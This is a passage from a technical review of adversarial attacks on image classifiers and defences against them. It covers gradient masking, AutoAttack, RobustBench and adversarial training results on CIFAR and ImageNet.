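- Some defences contain an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding. The attacker runs the network unchanged but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the operation returns nearly the same image that it received, the attacker can simply ignore it in the gradient.
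- Other defences make random choices at test time, so the gradient for one draw is a poor guide to the next. The attacker averages gradients over many draws.
- A third group runs a long computation before classifying, often an optimization loop, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes on its way back through it. The attacker searches only among images that the loop leaves unchanged, so the gradient need not pass through the loop.

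Athalye and colleagues used these techniques to defeat six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially. The table compares the accuracy originally claimed for some of these defences with their accuracy under the new attacks.

| Defence | Dataset | Original claim | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding each pixel value as a string of bits | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Altering the image first, e.g. by rebuilding it from clean patches | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
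| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving the image toward a more probable one under a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |

Adversarial training survived because its accuracy did not depend on a broken gradient. It adds no rounding, randomness or extra loop to the network. Athalye and colleagues point out that Mądry and colleagues had already run all the checks that usually reveal masking. Training with PGD probably helps too, since misleading gradients can lower the training loss only if they misdirect the attack at every step, from a new random start each time.

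Adversarial training was less effective when combined with a masking defence. With adversarial training, the bit-string encoding had a claimed accuracy of 80% under attack, but the new attack cut this to 30%, well below adversarial training alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used to train the network. The original evaluation contained a warning sign, since perturbations transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack that does worse must be failing for technical reasons. Other warning signs are that one gradient step does more harm than many, that random sampling finds perturbations gradient attacks miss, or that accuracy stays above zero when the attacker has no limit.

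### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an attempt at one. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen such defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, using only well-known techniques. The original evaluations had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

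One of the thirteen defenses, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps the largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a minute change to the image can switch many units on or off. This breaks the loss into small plateaus, and the gradient on one can't be used to predict the loss on the next. With adversarial training added, the claimed accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the plateaus by averaging gradients over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

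Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. It compared an image's logits with and without random noise, on the theory that adversarial examples are unusually sensitive to noise, and its developers reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues searched for perturbations that gave an image the same logits as an ordinary image of another class. The detector caught at most 17% of these, and none when they also averaged over the noise. It had relied on features of particular attacks that other attacks need not have.

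A third case is a generative classifier, different from the one by Schott and colleagues, that scores each class using random samples. Its scores varied so much that it mislabelled 5% to 10% of unaltered images on any given try, so an attacker could submit the same picture until the label came out wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. Six years later, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a cycle in which new defences are broken by later attacks. It treats adversarial training as an exception that remains empirically robust, though it takes a lot of computation and its robustness is limited to its own threat model.

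### Attacking each wrong class in turn

Even where gradients are sound, an attack can fail because it maximizes the wrong quantity. The predicted label stays constant until it flips, so it has no useful gradient, and attacks maximize a surrogate loss instead. Cevher argues that cross-entropy can favour a perturbation that leaves the label unchanged. The logit margin, $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$, avoids that problem because it is positive exactly when some wrong class has a higher logit than the correct class $y$.

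Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, show how the margin can lead PGD astray. Their toy example has a single input and three classes, and it is easy to give it numbers. Let class 0 be correct, let the perturbation δ lie between −1 and 1, and let

$$z_1 - z_0 = 0.8\,\delta - 1, \qquad z_2 - z_0 = -1.2\,\delta - 1.$$

As δ rises, class 1's score gets closer to the correct class's score but is still 0.2 below it at δ = 1. Class 2's score exceeds the correct class's near δ = −1, where the difference is +0.2. The margin is the larger of these two differences, which forms a V with its lowest point at δ = 0. If PGD starts anywhere to the right of 0, it moves to δ = 1, stops there and misses the adversarial examples near δ = −1. With two random starts, it finds one 75% of the time.

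MultiTargeted, a remedy that Cevher also recommends, runs the attack separately for each wrong class $t$, with the surrogate loss $z_t - z_y$. In the example, the run for class 1 fails, but the run for class 2 moves left from any starting point and succeeds. The attack is still untargeted, because any wrong label counts as a success. With ten classes, it has nine losses to maximize, so each gets fewer restarts for a fixed amount of computation. With a thousand classes, the attack can concentrate on the few wrong classes with the largest logits.

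Gowal and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the best possible perturbation under two conditions. The set of allowed perturbations must be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and the logits must be linear functions of the pixels throughout that set. Each difference $z_t - z_y$ is then linear too. A linear function on a convex set has no local peaks below its highest value, so gradient ascent run to completion reaches the maximum from any starting point. The largest margin is the largest of these maxima, so one run for each wrong class is enough to find it. Gradient ascent on the margin itself can stop at a lower value, because the maximum of several linear functions can have several peaks. L∞, L2 and L1 budgets give convex sets, but an L0 budget does not. If the budget is one pixel, for example, the midpoint between two perturbations that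 change different pixels changes both and exceeds the budget.

In a simulation of a million random linear classifiers with three classes, PGD on the margin with two restarts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs where an attack was possible. When only one of the two wrong classes was within reach, the rate dropped to 92.39%. A good defence leaves few wrong classes within reach, so ordinary PGD tends to miss more attacks on well-defended networks, where an accurate test matters most.

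The guarantee does not apply to deep networks, which are not linear. But adversarially trained networks for photographs behave almost linearly near their data, which suggests the method should work well on them. Gowal and colleagues tried it on three public networks, two by Mądry and colleagues and one trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. All the attacks in the last three columns were allowed about the same amount of computation, up to 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps on MNIST.

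| Network | Figure on its leaderboard | Tuned PGD | MultiTargeted | MultiTargeted alternating with the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, MNIST, 0.3 | 89.62% | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.36% |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.21% | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 56.53% | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.07% |

On MNIST, carefully tuned plain PGD did slightly better than the new method. Gowal and colleagues found that using many restarts matters more on MNIST than the choice of loss. They also found that the MNIST network is far from linear around its images, which fits the thresholding filters that Mądry and colleagues saw in it.

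The loss an attack uses can also change which defence looks best. On ImageNet at 16/255, a network with extra "denoising" blocks appeared more robust under ordinary PGD than the same network without them, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

### AutoAttack

A new attack of this kind lowers the accuracy of a sound defence by one to three points, while the masked defences lost nearly everything. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test that would reveal both without any tuning by the person who runs it. AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if it survives them all:

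1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, checks its progress at intervals, and halves the step when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss or the best value has stalled. After each halving it resumes from the best point so far.
2. Auto-PGD on a ratio of logit differences targets nine wrong classes one after another.
3. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again for nine wrong classes, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
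4. Square Attack changes the image at random, keeps the changes that help, and uses no gradients at all. It has 5,000 tries per image.

The ratio in the second attack guards against a simple form of masking. If we multiply all of a network's logits by 100, every label stays the same. But logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 500, 300 and 100, the correct class gets a probability that the computer rounds to exactly 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero. Croce and Hein therefore use

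$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the logits above, it equals −2/4 = −0.5 before the multiplication and −200/400 = −0.5 after it. (The version for a chosen wrong class has a slightly different denominator.)

AutoAttack found lower accuracy than reported for 48 of 49 deterministic networks from published defences. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining network, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used an attack that needed far more computation. The table shows six CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation budget of about 8/255, including defences by Atzmon and colleagues, Wang and Zhang, and Pang and colleagues.

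| Defence | Clean | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
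| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

For the Mądry and TRADES networks, the three gradient-based attacks agree to within about two percentage points. On other networks, they differ widely. The cross-entropy attack barely lowers the accuracy of the Atzmon and Pang networks, and FAB never succeeds on k-winners-take-all, where random search is the most effective attack. Large disagreement between attacks is a reason to suspect gradient masking.

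Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test rather than a final one. The k-winners-take-all defence, for example, kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 0.16% under an attack that Tramèr and colleagues built for it.

### Which defences RobustBench accepts

Since no fixed set of attacks is reliable on every defence, Croce and colleagues restricted the defences instead. RobustBench accepts a classifier only if it meets three conditions, which correspond closely to the three causes of masking above:

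- Its gradients with respect to the image must generally not be zero. This keeps out defences that round or quantize their inputs, on which AutoAttack's gradient-based components would find nothing.
- It must give the same output every time for the same image. Random choices add noise to the gradients, and they make robust accuracy itself ambiguous, because an image may be right on one run and wrong on the next.
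- It must not run an optimization loop while classifying. Computing gradients through such a loop is very expensive or impossible, and testing the defence usually takes a hand-made combination of losses.

The leaderboard's rules exclude some legitimate methods. Randomized smoothing, which comes with a guarantee, breaks the second rule. Schott and colleagues' generative classifier breaks the third, because it searches for the best-fitting image of every class. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax them if reliable standard tests appear.

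For networks that enter the leaderboard, AutoAttack flags results that may be unreliable, and anyone may submit a stronger attack. The leaderboard then lists the lowest accuracy found so far beside the AutoAttack figure. Adding a MultiTargeted attack lowered the accuracy of the top CIFAR-10 entry in the leaderboard's paper only from 66.58% to 66.56%.

### Measuring the whole curve

AutoAttack tests one budget at a time. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single budget can mislead, because one network may be more accurate at 8/255 and another at a slightly larger budget. The paper uses minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes each image's label, so one run gives robust accuracy at every budget. For example, if the distances found for four images are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05, robust accuracy is 100% at any budget below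 0.01, 50% at 0.03 and zero from 0.05 on.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark for comparing attacks. For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest distance found by any attack in a large pool. The resulting curve is its best estimate of the worst case, and an attack scores higher the closer its own curve comes to it. AttackBench counts every forward and backward pass so that all attacks have the same computing budget, and it records the best perturbation each attack finds instead of the last one.

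Scionis and colleagues then built an ensemble by repeatedly giving more passes to whichever attack would raise the average score most per extra pass, until they had spent 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. They chose the ensembles on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 passes, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks for L1, 12 for L2 and 10 for L∞. They also cover L0, which AutoAttack does not.

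The gains for L∞, the most common threat model, are small, and both methods score above 98.9 out of 100 on the held-out CIFAR-10 networks. The comparison also somewhat favours the new ensembles. The reference curve comes from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles, and AutoAttack's curve is interpolated between ten budgets, although AutoAttack was designed for only one.

The budget's effect on rankings may matter more. As the budget varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two under L∞. Scionis and colleagues propose ranking networks by the area under the whole curve, divided by the area for an imaginary network that does as well on each image as the best real one. This removes the need to choose a budget, but it also counts resistance to perturbations large enough to change what a picture shows.

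### Attacks that carry over from one network to another

Mądry and colleagues reported that using larger networks and training against stronger attacks both make perturbations from a substitute network less effective. They observed that the gradients of the source and target networks became less correlated as capacity grew.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, seem to have found the opposite. They trained 36 ImageNet architectures with "free" adversarial training and compared them with standard versions. In the main experiment, they computed perturbations of up to 16/255 on four small networks of each kind and applied them to eight larger networks of each kind. The table gives the larger networks' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a more effective attack.

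| Source of the perturbations | Adversarially trained target | Standard target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard network | 48.09% | 32.88% |

The two results partly concern different questions. Mądry and colleagues were mainly interested in how well a network resists transferred attacks, and adversarial training helps against perturbations from standard networks (48.09% against 32.88%). Awad and colleagues studied how well attacks made on a network transfer to others. The older data agree with their result, since Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost far more accuracy to perturbations from an adversarially trained copy than to those from an undefended one. The results still conflict when both networks are adversarially trained, since transfer between them was stronger than between two standard networks, not weaker.

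The size of the budget probably explains some of this. At 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget, adversarially trained networks are much less resistant. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested black-box attacks at 4/255. One of the strongest transfer attacks succeeded on 87.39% of images against a standard network and on 2.17% against an adversarially trained one from 2020. Using robust networks as sources raised success rates by 6.49 percentage points on average, so the effect is present but much smaller at the usual budget.

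Tramèr and colleagues warn against relying on transfer attacks to test a defence, because even the best typically succeed less than half the time and so can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

### How much the best attacks still miss

Evidence from attacks alone that the surviving images are robust is strongest when different methods stop finding more successful perturbations. MultiTargeted and AutoAttack, developed by separate groups, reduced the TRADES network's accuracy to 53.07% and 53.08%. This agreement makes a collapse like those of the masked defences unlikely. But both attacks depend largely on gradients and logit differences, so they could miss the same perturbations, and their agreement puts no limit on how many.

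A proof can limit how far accuracy under attack overstates a network's true robustness. The most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's comparison came from a method that trains for provable bounds. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96% at an L∞ budget of 0.3, and its developers had proved that no attack within that budget could reduce it below 93.32%. AutoAttack can therefore have missed a successful perturbation on at most 64 of the 10,000 test images.

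## What adversarial training has achieved on shared benchmarks

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The top network on RobustBench reaches 75.28% at the same budget, and its clean accuracy is also higher, at 93.60% compared with 87.14%. As Huang, Chen and Lin note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the competitive entries all rely on adversarial training. They differ from Mądry and colleagues' network in their losses, number of training images, network size and training length. Most papers changed several of these at once, so it is often hard to say how much each contributed.

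### TRADES

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) express robust error, the share of images that an attacker can get misclassified, as the sum of two parts. Natural error is the share that the network misclassifies without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that an allowed perturbation can push across the decision boundary. For Mądry and colleagues' network under AutoAttack, natural error is 12.86% and boundary error is at least 43.10%, so most of the robust error comes from images that the network classifies correctly when they are unaltered.

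Training only on attacked images lowers both errors through a single loss, with no way to adjust the balance between them. Zhang and colleagues' method, TRADES, gives each error its own term. For two classes, let $f(x)$ be a score whose sign is the predicted class, let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let $\phi$ be a decreasing function such as the logistic loss. TRADES minimizes the average of

$$\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{x'} \phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)$$

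over the training images, where $x'$ ranges over the allowed altered copies of $x$. The product $f(x)\,y$ is positive when the network classifies the clean image correctly, and $f(x)\,f(x')$ is positive when the clean image and its altered copy fall on the same side of the boundary. A smaller λ gives more weight to robustness.

Zhang and colleagues prove that terms like these give an upper bound on robust error, and that no bound of this kind can be tighter for every data distribution. PGD only approximates the maximum, so the bound does not certify any particular trained network.

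With many classes, researchers usually write the loss as

$$\ell(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \text{KL}\big(p_\theta(x) \,\|\, p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy on the clean image, $p_\theta$ is the network's vector of class probabilities and β takes over the role of 1/λ. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_j p_j \log(p_j/q_j)$, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. Suppose the network gives the correct class of two a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The cross-entropy is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226, so with β = 6 the total is 1.46, and nearly all of it comes from the change between the two images. If the network instead gives the correct class 0.3 on both images, the penalty is zero and only the cross-entropy pushes the network to improve. The divergence is at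 its minimum at the clean image, where its gradient is zero, so the attack has to start from a slightly altered copy.

Zhang and colleagues reported that TRADES reached a robust accuracy of about 57% on CIFAR-10, compared with at most about 47% for the defences that Athalye and colleagues had reviewed. AutoAttack later reduced the TRADES figure to 53.08%, still nine points above Mądry and colleagues' network. The gain over that network came entirely from boundary error, which fell to 31.84%, while natural error rose to 15.08%.

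### Robust overfitting

Some of that gain may be due to when training stopped. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary PGD training and tested it with ten-step PGD along the way. Its robust accuracy on test images was 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, at the 100th epoch, but fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

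Unlike the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training, robust overfitting sets in gradually, happens even when the training attack is strong, and leaves the network with much of its resistance to attack. The network learns to withstand attacks on its training images, but this carries over less and less to new ones. Ordinary deep networks suffer much less from overfitting, and people often train them until they fit the training data perfectly.

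Rice and colleagues found that early stopping alone could match the gains of nearly all the newer training algorithms of the time, including TRADES, so the TRADES loss probably doesn't account for the full nine points. TRADES still became the usual loss in later record-setting networks, and its β parameter makes it easy to choose the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

### More photographs

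Robust overfitting comes from fitting a limited set of images too closely, so more training images should help. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues added about 500,000 unlabelled images from the large web collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from. They trained an ordinary network on the labelled images, used it to predict labels for the new ones, and then trained a robust network on both sets.

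The TRADES penalty suits this procedure because it only penalizes changes in the prediction under attack, so the network can learn from unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the combined objective as a weighted average, in which labelled images use their true labels and unlabelled ones use the ordinary network's predictions, with a robustness penalty for each group. Carmon and colleagues' network reaches 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack and 89.69% on clean images. The extra images improved both figures, which TRADES alone did not.

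In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues then varied the loss, the network size, the activation function and the use of unlabelled images. Their best combination used a larger network, averaged its parameters during training, and replaced ReLU with SiLU, which curves smoothly near zero where ReLU has a sharp bend. The network was a WRN-70-16, a wide residual network with 70 layers, each 16 times as wide as in the basic design. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists it with 65.87% robust accuracy, about six points above Carmon and colleagues, and 91.10% clean accuracy. The same recipe without extra photographs reached only about 57% robust accuracy, so the added data accounted for more than eight points.

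### Images from diffusion models

Later work obtained a similar benefit without new photographs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and by starting from pure noise it can generate new ones. Gowal and colleagues used 100 million generated images for adversarial training in 2021, and Wang and colleagues used up to 50 million from a better diffusion model in 2023. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, list both results for the WRN-70-16 with the same batch size and length of training:

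| Source of generated images | Number | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Training on half as many images from a better generator raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points, which suggests that image quality matters. Network size matters less. With the 2021 images and the same schedule, moving from a WRN-28-10 (36 million parameters) to a WRN-70-16 (267 million) added 2.7 points.

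Huang and colleagues compare training with different numbers of generated images. A WRN-34-10 trained on the original photographs alone reached 55.27%. A WRN-28-10 of broadly similar size reached 63.35% with 1 million generated images and 67.31% with 20 million. The first million images helped much more than the next 19 million, even though the 20-million-image run also lasted six times as long as the 1-million-image run. Doubling the training time with the same million images added only 0.6 points.

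Surprisingly, generated images help even though Wang and colleagues' diffusion model learned from the same CIFAR-10 photographs as the classifier. They probably help partly by reducing robust overfitting, because a classifier can memorize 50,000 pictures much more easily than millions of variations on them. Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality is the main reason. They cite evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and suggest that this could help explain the benefit.

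Huang and colleagues also used the diffusion model's internal features, in addition to the images it generates. They added a loss term that pushes the classifier's internal features for an attacked image toward the diffusion model's features for a slightly noisy copy of the original. Without generated images, the term raised robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71% and clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18%. With 20 million generated images, the robust gain shrank to about half a percentage point. Huang and colleagues call the two uses complementary, but the smaller gain suggests that they also overlap.

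A control experiment by Huang and colleagues indicates that how the diffusion model is trained matters. They trained a network of the same architecture to classify noisy images and used its features as the target in place of the diffusion model's. With 1 million generated images, robust accuracy was 62.62%, lower than with no target.

### Vision transformers and longer training

Wide residual networks held the CIFAR records for years. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into small patches and exchanges information among all of them, while a residual network mostly combines neighbouring pixels layer by layer. Transformers tend to need more data, and Wu and colleagues argued that generated images could supply it.

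ViT-B/2, a medium-sized transformer, was more accurate when trained mostly on generated images than on real photographs alone. With only the original photographs, it had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD. With 90% generated images, the figures were 94.40% and 73.77%. With only generated images, accuracy under PGD was 73.56%.

Their largest network, ViT-L/2, reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 3.9 points above the best wide residual network in their comparison. The architecture explains only a little of this. Trained on the same 50 million images for the same 2,000 epochs (each as long as one pass through the original training set), ViT-B/2 scored 71.31% and the WRN-70-16 scored 70.69%, although the transformer has about a third as many parameters. The rest came from a larger transformer and much longer training:

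| Transformer | Parameters | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Tripling the training time helped the small transformer slightly more than switching to one with 3.5 times as many parameters. Wu and colleagues always tested the final network rather than a better one from earlier in training, so robust overfitting did not prevent gains from long training when there were enough generated images.

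The balance between clean and robust accuracy also looks different at this scale. Raising β, the weight on the robustness penalty, from 3 to 6 lowered ViT-B/2's clean accuracy from 94.35% to 93.07% and its robust accuracy from 71.31% to 70.69%.

### MeanSparse

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a still larger residual network, the WRN-94-16, on 300 million generated images, and it reached a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Amini and colleagues then modified the trained network using the method from *MeanSparse* (2024), and the modified version currently leads RobustBench.

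The method rests on the idea that small variations of an internal feature around its average carry little information about the class but give an attacker room to work. For each channel of the network, MeanSparse computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activations. It then replaces an activation $a$ with

$$\begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

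where α sets the width of the band. If the mean is 1.0 and the band extends 0.2 on either side, an activation of 1.1 becomes 1.0 and an activation of 1.5 stays as it is. A perturbation that moves the feature from 1.0 to 1.1 then has no effect on later layers. On Bartoldson and colleagues' network, this raised robust accuracy by 1.57 points to 75.28%, and clean accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points.

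This gain may be overstated. The output is constant inside the band, so its gradient there is zero, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients. They tried an adaptive attack only on a ResNet-18, a much smaller network. AutoAttack's random search somewhat reduces the risk of a false result, but a stronger attack designed for the large network might remove part of the gain. If such an attack removed the entire gain, Wu and colleagues' transformer would have the highest robust accuracy of the networks discussed here.

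No result published in 2025 or 2026 appears to exceed 75.28% at this budget. Huang and colleagues' best network, a ViT-B/2 with their added loss term, reached 72.03%.

### Results on three datasets

CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so each class has only 500 training images. Robust accuracy is much lower than on CIFAR-10, and the leading network reaches 44.78%. Wu and colleagues' transformer is 0.7 points behind it in robust accuracy but more than seven points ahead in clean accuracy, so it is arguably the better classifier.

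*EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software toolkit, reports a robust accuracy of 43.04% on ImageNet for a ViT-B/16 trained with ordinary adversarial training and no generated images. Huang and colleagues reached 51.62% with the same architecture by starting from DINOv3, a network that had learned general visual features from a very large collection of images. Adding four million generated images raised this to 54.88%, and their added loss term raised it to 55.53%. The two papers used different training settings, but a good starting point seems to matter at least as much on ImageNet as generated data.

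All robust accuracies in the table are under AutoAttack, with budgets of 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Defence and network | Main ingredients | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mądry, wide residual network | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, WRN-34-10 | Separate robustness penalty | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carmon, WRN-28-10 | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
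| CIFAR-10 | Gowal (2020), WRN-70-16 | The same, with a larger network, SiLU and averaging | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wang, WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson, WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wu and colleagues, ViT-L/2 | 50 million generated images, 10,000 epochs | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | *MeanSparse*, WRN-94-16 | Bartoldson's network, modified | 93.60% | 75.28% |
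| CIFAR-100 | Wang, WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated images | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wu and colleagues, ViT-L/2 | 50 million generated images, 6,000 epochs | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | *MeanSparse*, WRN-70-16 | Wang's network, modified | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | Mao and colleagues, ResNet-101 | Ordinary adversarial training | 69.51% | 41.04% |
| ImageNet | Mao and colleagues, Swin-B (a transformer) | Ordinary adversarial training | 75.05% | 47.42% |
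| ImageNet | Huang and colleagues, ConvNeXt-B | DINOv3 start, 4 million generated images, added loss term | 76.30% | 56.42% |
| ImageNet | *MeanSparse*, Swin-L | A robust transformer at 59.56%, modified | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Between the first and leading CIFAR-10 rows, natural error fell from 12.86% to 6.40% and measured boundary error fell from 43.10% to 18.32%. About four fifths of the total gain therefore comes from images that both networks label correctly when unaltered.

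### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

A clean accuracy of 93.60% sounds high until one compares it with ordinary networks, which papers on robustness rarely do. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, supplies the comparison for all 186 adversarially trained networks on four RobustBench leaderboards. Its main references for each robust network are:

- the best ordinary network on the public accuracy leaderboard Papers with Code, as well as the median and the median of the top ten
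- the best ordinary network published by the same year
- an ordinary network with the same architecture or, where nobody had published a figure for it, a related one.

One version of the Papers with Code references includes networks that the site marks as having used extra data, and the other excludes them. The table shows how many percentage points the robust networks fall below these references on average.

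| Leaderboard | Robust networks | Best ordinary network | Best by the same year | Median ordinary network | Same or related architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 29.4 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 17.8 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

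These averages include many old and weak defences. For the ten most robust networks on the CIFAR-10 L∞ leaderboard, the average gap to the best ordinary network is 5.9 points, about half the average for all 98. The top-ten gap is still 21.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet.

The larger gap is relevant to someone choosing a classifier to deploy, because they could have used the best ordinary network instead. But this gap combines the effect of adversarial training with differences in architecture and data. CoCa, the best ordinary ImageNet network in the comparison, was trained on billions of additional images. Its accuracy of 91.0% is the reference even in the version of the comparison meant to exclude extra data, so that filter evidently does not work as intended.

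Comparing each robust network with an ordinary one of the same architecture comes closer to isolating the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, but about half of the matches are only approximate. For example, the reference for the WRN-70-16 is the much smaller WRN-40-8, which has a published accuracy of 95.34% on CIFAR-10. That is lower than the 96.0% listed for the WRN-28-10, so the comparison probably understates how much accuracy robust versions of the WRN-70-16 lose. The leading CIFAR-10 network for L2 perturbations has 95.51% clean accuracy, which is 0.17 points above this reference but 4.0 points below the best ordinary network.

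On CIFAR-100, the error seems to go in the opposite direction, overstating the gap. The top network has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, and VanillaBench reports a gap of 20.21 points between it and a related architecture. This implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%, which is exactly the WRN-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the WRN-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. A CIFAR-10 accuracy appears to have been used in the CIFAR-100 comparison by mistake, so the 14.0 points from exact matches is a better estimate than 17.5, though it is based on only ten networks.

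Comparing networks with the same architecture still doesn't control for training data. The leading robust networks were trained on tens or hundreds of millions of generated images, which raised their clean accuracy considerably, while most published ordinary networks were not. Measuring how much adversarial training itself lowers clean accuracy would require training the same architecture on the same images with and without attacks.

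### What a leaderboard can show

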